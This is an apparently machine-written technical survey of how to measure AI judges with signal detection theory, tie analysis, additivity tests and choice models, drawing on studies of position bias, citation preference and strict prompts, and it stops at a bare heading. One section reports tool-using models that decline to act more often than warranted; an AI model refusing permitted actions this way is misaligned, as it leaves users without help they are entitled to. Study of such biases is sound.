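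For the invented judge, 200 staircase trials would give a standard error of about 0.19 errors, compared with 0.23 for 200 trials spread evenly from zero to five errors. Both figures assume that every trial uses an independent question.

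## Separating a judge's power to discriminate from its readiness to choose

A judge that always says yes will seem to detect every error, so experiments based on signal detection theory also include trials with no error. Researchers use both kinds of trial to estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is how well it tells trials with an error from trials without one, and its criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before it says yes.

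### Hits, false alarms and two numbers

Suppose a judge reads one answer at a time and reports whether it contains a factual error. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed answers in which the judge reports an error. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of correct answers in which it reports one.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the theory to Fechner's idea that every sensation is a noisy measurement. For a judge, this means that each answer gives some amount of evidence of an error, that the amount varies from answer to answer, and that the judge reports an error whenever the evidence exceeds its criterion. If the evidence follows a normal curve for both kinds of answer, with the same spread, then

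d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

Here z is Thurstone's conversion of a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence from flawed answers and the average from correct ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the judge is biased toward calling answers correct, and a negative c toward reporting errors.

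In an invented case, a developer tells a judge to report an error only when it is sure.

| Invented judge | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.04 | −0.52 | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| Stricter prompt | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.39 | −1.17 | 1.56 | +0.39 |

The stricter prompt made the judge more cautious and left its sensitivity unchanged. Its effect on accuracy depends on the share of flawed answers in the test set. If a tenth of the answers are flawed, the stricter prompt raises accuracy from 71.5% to 85.7%. If nine tenths are flawed, it lowers accuracy from 83.5% to 67.3%. If half are flawed, accuracy hardly changes.

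In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show how this can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. They compared two judges on 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable answers, while judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B was more accurate (90% against 85%), mainly because most answers were acceptable and B rarely flagged anything.

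They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate (H) and the share of acceptable answers that the judge does not flag (1 − FA). It suits their purpose of comparing how often two models misbehave. If the true rates differ by Δ, the judge will measure a difference of (H − FA)Δ, and balanced accuracy increases with H − FA. A scores higher on this measure, 81% to 75%.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the mix of answers, but it still depends on the criterion. In Wixted's example of a memory test, one person has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and another has 98% and 50%. Their balanced accuracies are 84% and 74%, yet d' is about 2.0 for both. The second person just says yes more often. By the same formulas, Collot and colleagues' judge A has a d' of 1.74 and B has 1.58, so A is slightly better at telling the cases apart. Their criteria differ more, at 0.17 and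 0.61.

### When the spreads are unequal

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that d' is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and have the same spread. Testing this takes more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. The experimenter can get several pairs by having the judge rate its suspicion from 1 to 6 and placing the cut-off between each two neighbouring ratings in turn. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) then gives a straight line if the curves are normal, and its slope, s, is the spread for correct answers divided by the spread for flawed ones.

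A slope below 1 seems likely for judges of answers, because some errors are glaring and others are subtle. It would change the conclusion about the invented prompt. Suppose s is 0.6. A judge that starts at H = 0.85 and FA = 0.30, and changes nothing but its criterion, will reach H = 0.74 when FA falls to 0.12. The usual formula would then give a d' of 1.82 and suggest an improvement that never happened. The stricter prompt actually produced an H of only 0.65, so it would have damaged the judge's sensitivity after all. A measure that allows for unequal spreads,

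d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s z(FA))

falls from 1.64 to 1.32.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes between about 0.5 and 0.85 in three small language models, with a slope below 1 in all 42 conditions. (The paper's formula puts s on the other term, which is right only if s is the inverse ratio.) The models, two versions of Llama-3-8B (2024) and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (2024), were answering trivia questions rather than acting as judges. As evidence, Cacioli used the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer, and tested how well this separated right answers from wrong ones.

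### Temperature and the criterion

Cacioli mainly tested whether temperature works like a payoff in a psychology experiment. Paying people more for hits, or fining them for false alarms, changes their criterion but not their sensitivity. Across 168,000 trials, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 changed both. The criterion moved steadily in one direction, and sensitivity, measured as the probability that a random right answer had more evidence behind it than a random wrong one, rose by 0.07 to 0.15.

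The models hadn't become more knowledgeable. The base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 59% to 34% accuracy on one set of questions. A model writes different answers at a higher temperature, so Cacioli was measuring a different set of answers at each setting, whereas a person in a hearing experiment hears the same tone whatever the payoff.

A judge's temperature doesn't change the answers it reads, so the result may not carry over. If a judge gives its verdict immediately and its log-odds of saying yes are ℓ at a temperature of 1, its probability of saying yes at temperature T is sigmoid(ℓ/T). Log-odds of 2 give 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2, while log-odds of 0 give 50% at any temperature. Raising the temperature should therefore make verdicts noisier without moving the point at which the judge is undecided. An experimenter with access to the token probabilities can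 move that point by adding a constant to ℓ.

Prompting is a less precise way to shift the criterion. Cacioli also told the models to answer conservatively, but this barely moved the criterion and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25.

### Models that are reluctant to act

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents that must decide whether to use a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b (2024) and Phi-3.5-mini (2024) had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. A developer would need to make gemma-2-9b call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

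A criterion is hard to compare across benchmarks because the midpoint depends on how difficult each benchmark's examples are. Dong and colleagues built a test with a fixed zero. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. They used a rule to score how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, from −3 to +3. They fitted a psychometric function to each model's replies and used its slope as the sensitivity and the score at which it crosses 50% as the criterion.

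Researchers tested 44 open models. With step-by-step reasoning off, they could determine the criterion for 21 of them, and 18 of those 21 answered yes less often than the rule warranted. Model size didn't explain the differences in criterion. Two 2025 releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria on opposite sides of zero.

Some of this caution was just a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?") so that "No" meant using the tool. Averaging the criteria from the two wordings cancels any preference for "No", just as averaging both presentation orders cancels a position bias. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference for "No" accounted for nearly all the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after this correction. An experimenter can check an AI judge similarly by asking whether an answer contains an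 error and, in a separate call, whether it is free of errors.

Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion. They added a fixed vector to the internal activations of four models, then trained each model to imitate its own altered copy. The trained models became readier to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. For two of the four, the data were good enough to rule out all but a small change. Accuracy mostly rose on benchmarks where a model had been too cautious, and mostly fell or stayed level where it had been too ready to act.

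### A feature that makes judges suspicious

A feature of an answer can also move a judge's criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI judges to accept or reject restaurant recommendations after reading customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or failed exactly one, and the judges were always shown a review that exposed the failure. The recommending assistant's account of how it had checked its work varied from nothing to a long description of every step.

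A detailed account made the judges reject more correct recommendations. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the five judges rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one. The extreme case was qwen3-next-80b (2025), which went from 58% to 96% with the longest account. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 (both 2026) changed much less. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced the false rejections, but for the three judges other than Claude they still rose with the length of the account.

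Chen and colleagues attribute the whole fall in accuracy, from 80% to 70%, to a shift in the criterion. False rejections clearly increased, but the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weak. The judges caught every one of roughly 285 flawed recommendations that came with a detailed account, so d' cannot be calculated directly, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of trials, which gives a d' of about 2.7. A single miss would have lowered it to 2.3. To measure sensitivity properly, the experimenter needs flaws that the judge sometimes misses.

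### Identical answers as a null measurement

The theory also applies to judges that compare two answers and may declare a tie. For these judges, the trials with nothing to find are pairs of equally good answers. The clearest case is an answer paired with an exact copy of itself, because we know without labeling the pair that the correct verdict is a tie. If the judge picks a winner, the cause must be something other than the answers' content, such as their position or a bias against declaring ties.

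In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) called this false preference "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark. They gave three judges from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) 40 trials comparing two copies of the same ordinary text, and all three declared a tie every time. But Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 trials in which both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the two sets of trials would have given it a false preference rate of 67%, even though it made no mistakes on ordinary text.

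Passing this test shows little, because a judge only has to notice that the texts match. Usami and colleagues therefore wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and showed each pair in both orders. Reversing the order splits the false preferences into three patterns:

false preference rate = same answer wins twice + same position wins twice + ½ (one win and one tie)

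Each term on the right is a share of pairs. The last term is halved because only one of the two verdicts in such a pair is a false preference.

| Judge | False preference rate | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | One win, one tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 27 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 0 | 5 of 60 | 21 of 60 |

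The first two judges have almost the same rate for different reasons. Llama-3.1-8B chose by position, while Qwen2.5-14B consistently favoured one answer in nearly half the pairs. The favoured answers might have been slightly better written, since answers that meet the same requirements can still differ in quality. Usami and colleagues later left similar pairs out of their main results because no human had confirmed that the answers were equivalent.

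### What a strict prompt did to Qwen2.5-32B

A judge could get a perfect score on null trials by always declaring a tie, so Usami and colleagues added a test with graded quality gaps. Each of ten tasks had five requirements, and the better answer met every requirement the worse one met, plus one to five more. At the smallest gap, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better answer 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B 100% and Qwen2.5-32B 94%. At the largest gap, all three picked it every time.

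They then gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt. Its false preference rate on the reworded pairs fell from 25.8% to zero, but it now picked the better answer at the smallest gap only 50% of the time. In the other half of those trials it mostly declared a tie.

This looks like the invented judge, with a higher criterion and the same sensitivity. Usami and colleagues drew that conclusion in the first version of their paper but have since withdrawn it. A rough calculation shows why two prompts aren't enough to tell whether sensitivity stayed the same. If a correct choice counts as a hit and a false preference as a false alarm, d' is about 2.2 under the original prompt. Under the strict prompt, the observed false-alarm rate was 0 out of 120, and d' depends on the true rate. It rises to about 2.7 if the true rate is 0.4% and falls to about 2.0 if it is 2.5%, and both rates are consistent with the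 data.

### Neutral and strict prompts on 102 fresh tasks

The main study used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2 that the judges had not seen in the earlier experiments. For each task, the judge compared the benchmark's preferred answer with an exact copy of that answer and with a rejected answer of similar length. The neutral prompt asked for the better response and allowed a tie if the two were about equal. The strict prompt allowed a choice only for "a material quality advantage" and told the judge to declare a tie if the evidence was insufficient.

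Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B (2026) never chose between identical copies under either prompt. The table gives their verdicts on the 204 comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Judge and prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Tie | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 (82%) | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 (59%) | 16 | 67 | 1 |
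| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 (87%) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 (79%) | 28 | 14 | 0 |

Usami and colleagues decided in advance that a useful judge should pick the preferred answer at least 75% of the time, with the lower 95% confidence bound above that level. Both judges passed with the neutral prompt, with lower bounds of 78% and 83%. Both failed with the strict prompt, where Qwen3.6-35B missed by only half a point, at 74.5%, and Qwen2.5-32B reached 54%. All four combinations of judge and prompt would have passed a test that used only duplicates.

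For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt removed 19 wrong choices but also 48 right ones. If the invalid reply counts as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is better only if a tie does less than about 27% as much harm as a wrong choice. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt is worse no matter how little harm a tie does, because wrong choices and ties both increased.

Those extra wrong choices are hard to explain by a higher criterion alone, though there were only five. Qwen2.5-32B's success rate also fell much more in one presentation order (from 87% to 46%) than in the other (from 78% to 72%). The strict prompt seems to have changed how this judge responded to presentation order as well as how much evidence it required, although Usami and colleagues can't rule out a change in the serving system during the run.

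The size of the drop depended on the judge. On the same 102 tasks, the strict prompt led to a drop of only 1.0 percentage points for qwen3.8-flash-next (2026) and 2.5 for gpt-oss-120b (2025). The drop could also depend on the type of task. In a further test of 485 tasks under the strict prompt, Qwen3.5-35B (2026) picked the preferred answer 80% of the time overall, but only 38% of the time on tasks about following precise instructions.

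### Citations that add nothing

Strict prompts are a common remedy for bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (September 2026), Zhao, Wang and Chen tested how these prompts affect a judge. They took 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several documents, and wrote a plain answer to each, along with a second version that had the same content plus source titles, citation markers and a block of quoted evidence.

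GPT-5.5 (2026) chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. When Claude and DeepSeek compared identical plain answers, they always declared a tie, so that test alone would have missed their preference for citations.

When Zhao and colleagues added padding without citations, GPT-5.5 chose the plain version 99.5% of the time, so extra length wasn't the reason. It chose the version with only source labels added in 58.8% of its verdicts, which suggests that the appearance of having sources matters most.

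A judge's preference for citations could distort a ranking of systems. Zhao and colleagues ran a small tournament that included two versions of a question-answering system, which gave the same full answers but differed in whether they included citations. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the version with citations earned 98% of the available points and the version without them earned 67%.

### How much discrimination the remedy costs

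Zhao and colleagues wrote five prompts of increasing strictness. The first asks for the better response. The second adds a warning not to prefer a response merely because it appears to cite sources. The third tells the judge to ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect the substance. The fourth tells it to judge correctness first and use completeness of support only as a tiebreaker. The fifth requires a tie whenever both final answers are correct and the responses differ only in features such as presentation or how detailed their reasoning is.

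The strictest approach removed the bias, with all three judges declaring every equivalent pair a tie. To see what else it removed, Zhao and colleagues made 100 pairs in which both final answers were correct but the cited response left out a step of the supporting argument. Two people independently judged the plain response better in 91 of them. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the plain response was better.

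| Judge (year) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B (2025) | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

Almost all the lost verdicts became ties. The collapse under the fifth prompt is unsurprising, because that prompt instructs the judge to ignore the difference that makes the plain response better. A judge that obeys will score low, so its score doesn't show that it can no longer detect the difference. Zhao and colleagues treat this prompt as a stress test for much the same reason.

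The fourth prompt is stronger evidence because it explicitly lets judges break ties by completeness of support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still declared a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma-3-12B in 57%. GPT-5.5, which had the strongest preference for citations, declared almost no ties.

The first column shows that the judges had little bias to remove on these pairs. Even with the plainest prompt, a missing step outweighed the citations almost every time. The citations mattered when the responses were nearly equal, as in another 100 pairs where the cited response was only a little vaguer. On those pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the cited response 50.5% of the time with the first prompt and never with the mild warning in the second. The warning also eliminated such choices by Claude and DeepSeek, and it lowered the three judges' scores by at most 3 points on the pairs with a missing step. It therefore makes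 sense for a developer to try the mildest wording first and make it stricter only if the bias remains.

### Three kinds of tie

A judge is right to declare a tie between equivalent responses. It can also reasonably declare a tie to express doubt, which Zhao and colleagues call a calibrated tie. In 96% of the pairs where one response was only slightly vaguer, at least one of the two human annotators declared a tie, and the judges did so at similar rates under the third and fourth prompts. But when people clearly prefer one response, a tie loses information the developer wanted.

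The experimenter can compare a judge's ties with people's to find out which kind of tie the judge is producing. On the pairs with a missing step, people declared a tie on 9% of items. Under the fourth prompt, Claude declared a tie on 42% of items, and people had also tied on only 12% of those. DeepSeek declared a tie on 33% of items, and people had also tied on 15% of those. Random ties would have matched people's about 9% of the time, so these judges' ties had little to do with human doubt.

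An experimenter can also check whether a judge that declares a tie can still tell the responses apart, by presenting the tied pairs again in both orders without the option of a tie. If the judge picks the better response much more than half the time, the strict prompt has mostly raised its criterion for declaring a winner, and a milder prompt should recover the lost verdicts. If its choices are close to even, it no longer detects the difference.

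Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost verdicts by splitting each judgment into two calls. In the first, the judge rewrites each response in a fixed form that lists the final answer, the supporting facts and any missing support, but omits citations. In the second, it compares the two forms. With this method, the five judges picked the better response 96.5% to 100% of the time on the pairs with a missing step, and the three commercial judges still declared a tie on every equivalent pair. In the tournament, GPT-5.5 gave the cited and plain versions of the system 83% of the points each.

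The procedure costs more than five times as much as a single call. Part of its success may also come from the form itself, because a judge that has already written "missing support" next to one response has done most of the comparison before the second call begins. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effects of the two stages.

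## When a feature's effect depends on its surroundings

A developer might summarise an AI judge in one table, where a list is worth +0.8, flattery +0.3 and a factual error −1.2. To predict the judge's verdicts from these weights, the developer has to assume that they add together, that they don't depend on the other answers being compared, and that they hold for every prompt, but any of these assumptions can fail.

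### Testing whether effects add

The additive model of the hiring scores explained 90% of their variance, but a model that fits this well can still hide interactions. An interaction can also come from the scale alone. Suppose a judge adds up an answer's merits but can't score above 10. Adding a list might then raise a weak answer's score by a full point and a strong one's by 0.2. This interaction never affects which answer ranks higher, and stretching the top of the scale would remove it. It therefore makes sense to check whether the effects add up on at least one scale that keeps the answers in the same order.

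Luce and Tukey's 1964 paper, *Simultaneous conjoint measurement*, made it possible to test whether rescaling the scores can make features' effects additive, using only the order of the scores. The first condition is that a feature's levels must rank in the same order whatever the other features are. If lists raise the scores of short answers but lower those of long ones, no order-preserving rescaling will make the effects additive.

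The second condition is double cancellation. Let a, b and c be levels of one feature and x, y and z levels of another, and let ≥ mean "at least as good as".

If (a,y) ≥ (b,x) and (b,z) ≥ (c,y), then (a,z) ≥ (c,x).

An additive judge scores each answer by adding two terms, f for one feature and g for the other. If f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y), then adding the two inequalities and cancelling f(b) and g(y) gives f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x).

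These invented scores violate the condition.

| Invented scores | Short (x) | Medium (y) | Long (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors (a) | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| One error (b) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| No errors (c) | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The medium answer with two errors beats the short one with one error (5 against 4), so going from short to medium makes up for an error. The long answer with one error beats the medium one with none (9 against 8), so going from medium to long makes up for another. If the judge were additive, going from short to long would make up for both errors, but the long answer with two errors scores 6, below the short, correct one at 7. The problem is easy to miss by eye because every row and column rises steadily.

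Passing the test once is weak evidence. Nine answers can be ranked in 42 ways so that every row and column rises, and only six of those rankings violate double cancellation. Using more levels makes the test stricter.

Noise is the usual obstacle when people give the ratings, because the conditions are exact and a single careless rating can violate them. A reward model that always gives the same input the same score avoids this problem, so the experimenter can test each question separately and report the share that fail the conditions. For an AI judge, the experimenter should first average the scores over several runs, then ignore orderings based on tiny differences.

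### When another answer changes the odds

In the conditional logit model, the odds of choosing answer A over answer B are exp(V_A)/exp(V_B). No other answer appears in this ratio, so adding a third shouldn't change it. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A reward model satisfies it because it scores each answer separately, but an AI judge that reads all the answers together might not.

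Near-copies are the classic problem for the independence assumption. If A and B each win half the time, the assumption implies that after an exact copy of B is added, each of the three will win a third of the time. A judge that treats the copies as one option would still choose A half the time.

Adding a clearly inferior option can also change people's choices. Suppose A is correct but plain, while B has one error and good formatting. Now add C, which has two errors and slightly worse formatting than B. B beats C on both features, but A beats C only on accuracy. Adding an option like C tends to make people favour B. This is called the attraction effect. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, show that it can happen if people credit an option for its full rank on each feature. With only A and B, each ranks first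 on one feature and second on the other. Adding C pushes A down to third on formatting, while B keeps both its ranks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write such effects in *DeepHalo* as extra terms in an option's utility. In this example, B's utility becomes V_B + v_B(C). The extra term is positive if C makes B look better by comparison and negative if C is a similar option that takes some of B's support. Using a single table of weights sets all these terms to zero.

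In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested independence on jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a list. For the October 2026 study, they registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model for less than $7. The model sorted texts, such as bank customers' queries, into categories rather than grading answers, so the results may not carry over to AI judges.

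Adding a third label of any kind moved the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one by more than the variation between runs. The typical shift in log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, enough to turn an even split into 55:45 or 63:37. Even an irrelevant news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds by more than 0.2. The final choice was more stable. Among the bank queries, adding any label except a paraphrase changed it 5% to 6% of the time.

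Similar options drew support from each other only in some cases. A label similar to the wrong answer moved the log-odds by 0.10 towards the correct answer, while a label similar to the correct answer had no detectable effect. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas independence would predict a fall to about 49%. They did not test the attraction effect with an option that was clearly worse than only one of the others.

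Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label nearly eliminated the dependence, but the top label was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Showing the options together apparently helped the model choose correctly, even though it made the probabilities harder to compare between lists.

Some evidence also comes from AI judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B (both 2024) rank three answers, then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger. These rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5% when the replaced answer came first in the list. The test had no condition in which all three answers stayed the same, so some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

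Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, ran a more careful test with four judges: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each judge chose among three answers, two from closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and one from an unrelated outsider. In the control condition, another unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the relatives. With both relatives present, the log-odds of choosing the outsider over the relative that appeared in both conditions were 0.10 higher on average than in the control, so the relatives did compete more with each other than with the outsider.

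But when Bakshi and colleagues made the comparison within each prompt, the shift fell to 0.03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The shift was clear for only two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.12 each. An invented example shows how combining prompts can create such an effect.

| Invented share of choices | Outsider | First twin | Second twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, two answers | 25% | 75% | – |
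| Maths, three answers | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Writing, two answers | 75% | 25% | – |
| Writing, three answers | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Average, two answers | 50% | 50% | – |
| Average, three answers | 37% | 31% | 31% |

On each prompt, the odds between the outsider and the first twin stay the same when the second twin is added, at 1 to 3 for maths and 3 to 1 for writing. In the averages across prompts, they move from even to about 1.2 to 1, because the twins do well or badly on the same prompts. An experimenter should therefore test independence within prompts before concluding that the judge is comparing answers differently.

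### Cycles rule out any single scale

A judge's verdicts can be inconsistent even when it sees only two answers at a time. Suppose it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each answer had a single score, the first two verdicts would mean that A scores higher than C, and the third would mean the opposite. No formula that gives each answer one score can therefore explain all three verdicts, even if it includes interactions between features.

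A judge can produce a cycle even if its verdicts aren't random. Suppose a judge chooses whichever answer is better on more features, and the answers rank from best to worst as A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models from 2023 for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three competing models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. Coin flips would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than guessing.

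Position bias explains some of the cycles. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on which answer came first. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but led to more cycles. The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues compared 20 models by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both orders. Averages can therefore give a consistent ranking even when individual verdicts are inconsistent.

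Tripathi and colleagues found the same problem in other judges, with intransitive verdicts in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. In its summary of the recent literature, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes intransitivity as common, and worse in weaker judges.

Noisy verdicts will contain some cycles by chance, so Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a condition on probabilities. Under a single scale with independent noise, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, but not to grade answers. Nearly every combination of model and task produced more violations than a single noisy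 scale could explain, and fixing the prompt and presentation order did not remove them.

### Crowded comparisons and conspicuous differences

The number of features that vary might also change how much each one counts. Fu and Li (2025) argue in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* that people divide limited attention among the features they see. If the features in an experiment carry only 40% of the weight in real decisions, the experiment will overstate each effect by a factor of 2.5 (1/0.4).

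They found some support for this in 67 published experiments on choosing political candidates, where the effect of a candidate's gender was smaller when the profiles listed more attributes. They then ran two experiments with 1,200 Americans each. The second allowed only small differences between the candidates, to make any one feature less conspicuous.

| Effect of gender, by number of attributes per candidate | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
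|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (differences of any size) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Second experiment (small differences only) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

In the first experiment, the effect shrank and then changed sign. In the second it stayed positive, as Fu and Li predicted, but it rose and fell so erratically that these results are weak evidence. A data set on hotel rooms with 4 to 22 attributes showed a similar pattern. The effects of internet access and the view were fairly stable, while those of pillows and closets changed sign. Few of the estimates were statistically significant, however.

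An AMCE can also shrink without any change in attention, because the other features determine some of the choices. To show that the judge itself has changed, an experimenter should compare part-worths, or their ratios, across designs with different numbers of features.

Fu and Li measure how noticeable a difference between two values is by dividing either value's distance from their average by that average. Answers of 100 and 600 words average 350, so the measure for length is 250/350, or 0.71. If one answer has one error and the other has two, the measure for errors is 0.33. The theory predicts that length would get extra weight in this comparison. If the answers had 300 and 350 words, the measure for length would drop to 0.08 and errors would get the extra weight. This prediction needs to be tested on AI judges, since they don't get tired or skim as people do.

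The shopping agents provide some related evidence, because a 1% price difference decided almost every choice between otherwise identical listings. Bakshi and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a site that compares language models. Votes between two versions of the same model were more decisive than the models' overall scores predicted, with log-odds 1.37 times as large. The answers in a counterfactual pair are even more alike than those from two versions of a model, so these pairs may exaggerate how much a feature matters between ordinary answers.

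A feature can also have a larger effect when the judge sees two answers together. Tripathi and colleagues took the losing answer in a pair and rewrote it in a more assertive, complex or flattering style. With four Llama and Qwen judges from 2024, the rewrite changed the preference in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of cases where the judge scored each answer separately.

Researchers could test a judge directly by measuring the exchange rate between lists and errors when two, then four, then eight other features vary. If the rate stays the same, crowding probably isn't a problem for that judge.

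### Opposite effects on different prompts

The mixed-effects model used to analyse results by question gives each prompt its own effect, β + v. Statisticians also call it a hierarchical model, because it estimates the individual effects and their distribution together. It usually assumes that these effects are normally distributed with mean β and standard deviation τ.

Suppose lists add 0.2 points on average and τ is also 0.2. Lists then lower the score on 16% of prompts. If the experimenter measures each prompt's effect with a standard error of 0.5, however, 36% of the measured effects will be negative, mostly because of noise. The hierarchical model corrects for this by pulling each result towards the average:

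estimate = w × measured effect + (1 − w) × average effect

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error for that prompt, so w is 0.14. A prompt with a measured effect of −0.6 gets an estimate of +0.09. The experimenter needs more data before concluding that the judge penalizes lists on that prompt.

The normal curve is a poor assumption when prompts fall into distinct groups. Suppose lists add one point to instructions and cost one point in personal letters. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero. A hierarchical model with a single normal curve would report a large spread, which is a useful warning, but it would also imply that lists have little effect on many prompts, when there are no such prompts. Adding a term for the type of prompt solves this if the experimenter knows which types matter:

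effect on a prompt = β + γ × type + v

A judge can even have opposed preferences on a single prompt. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of picking the bulleted answer in half its runs and a 10% chance in the other half. Overall, it picks that answer 50% of the time, as an indifferent judge would. Repeating this comparison can't tell the two judges apart, but comparisons among several answers sometimes can, because combining two consistent rankings can produce preference cycles.

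Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, in which each verdict comes from one of several rankings. Describing the verdicts of Gemma 4 31B (2026) took only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but the equivalent of about three for the jokes. For Gemma 3 12B (2025), it took about two for the dilemmas and one for the jokes. Noise that is correlated between similar options can also violate the condition that Chawla and colleagues tested, so mixed rankings are not the only possible explanation for a violation.

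Averaging across judges can hide differences in the same way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) covers fifteen judges and finds a strong preference for wordy answers in the cheap ones but none in the frontier ones. An average weight for length would be too low for the cheap judges and too high for the frontier judges.

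## Deciding which effects are faults, and what correction and training do with them

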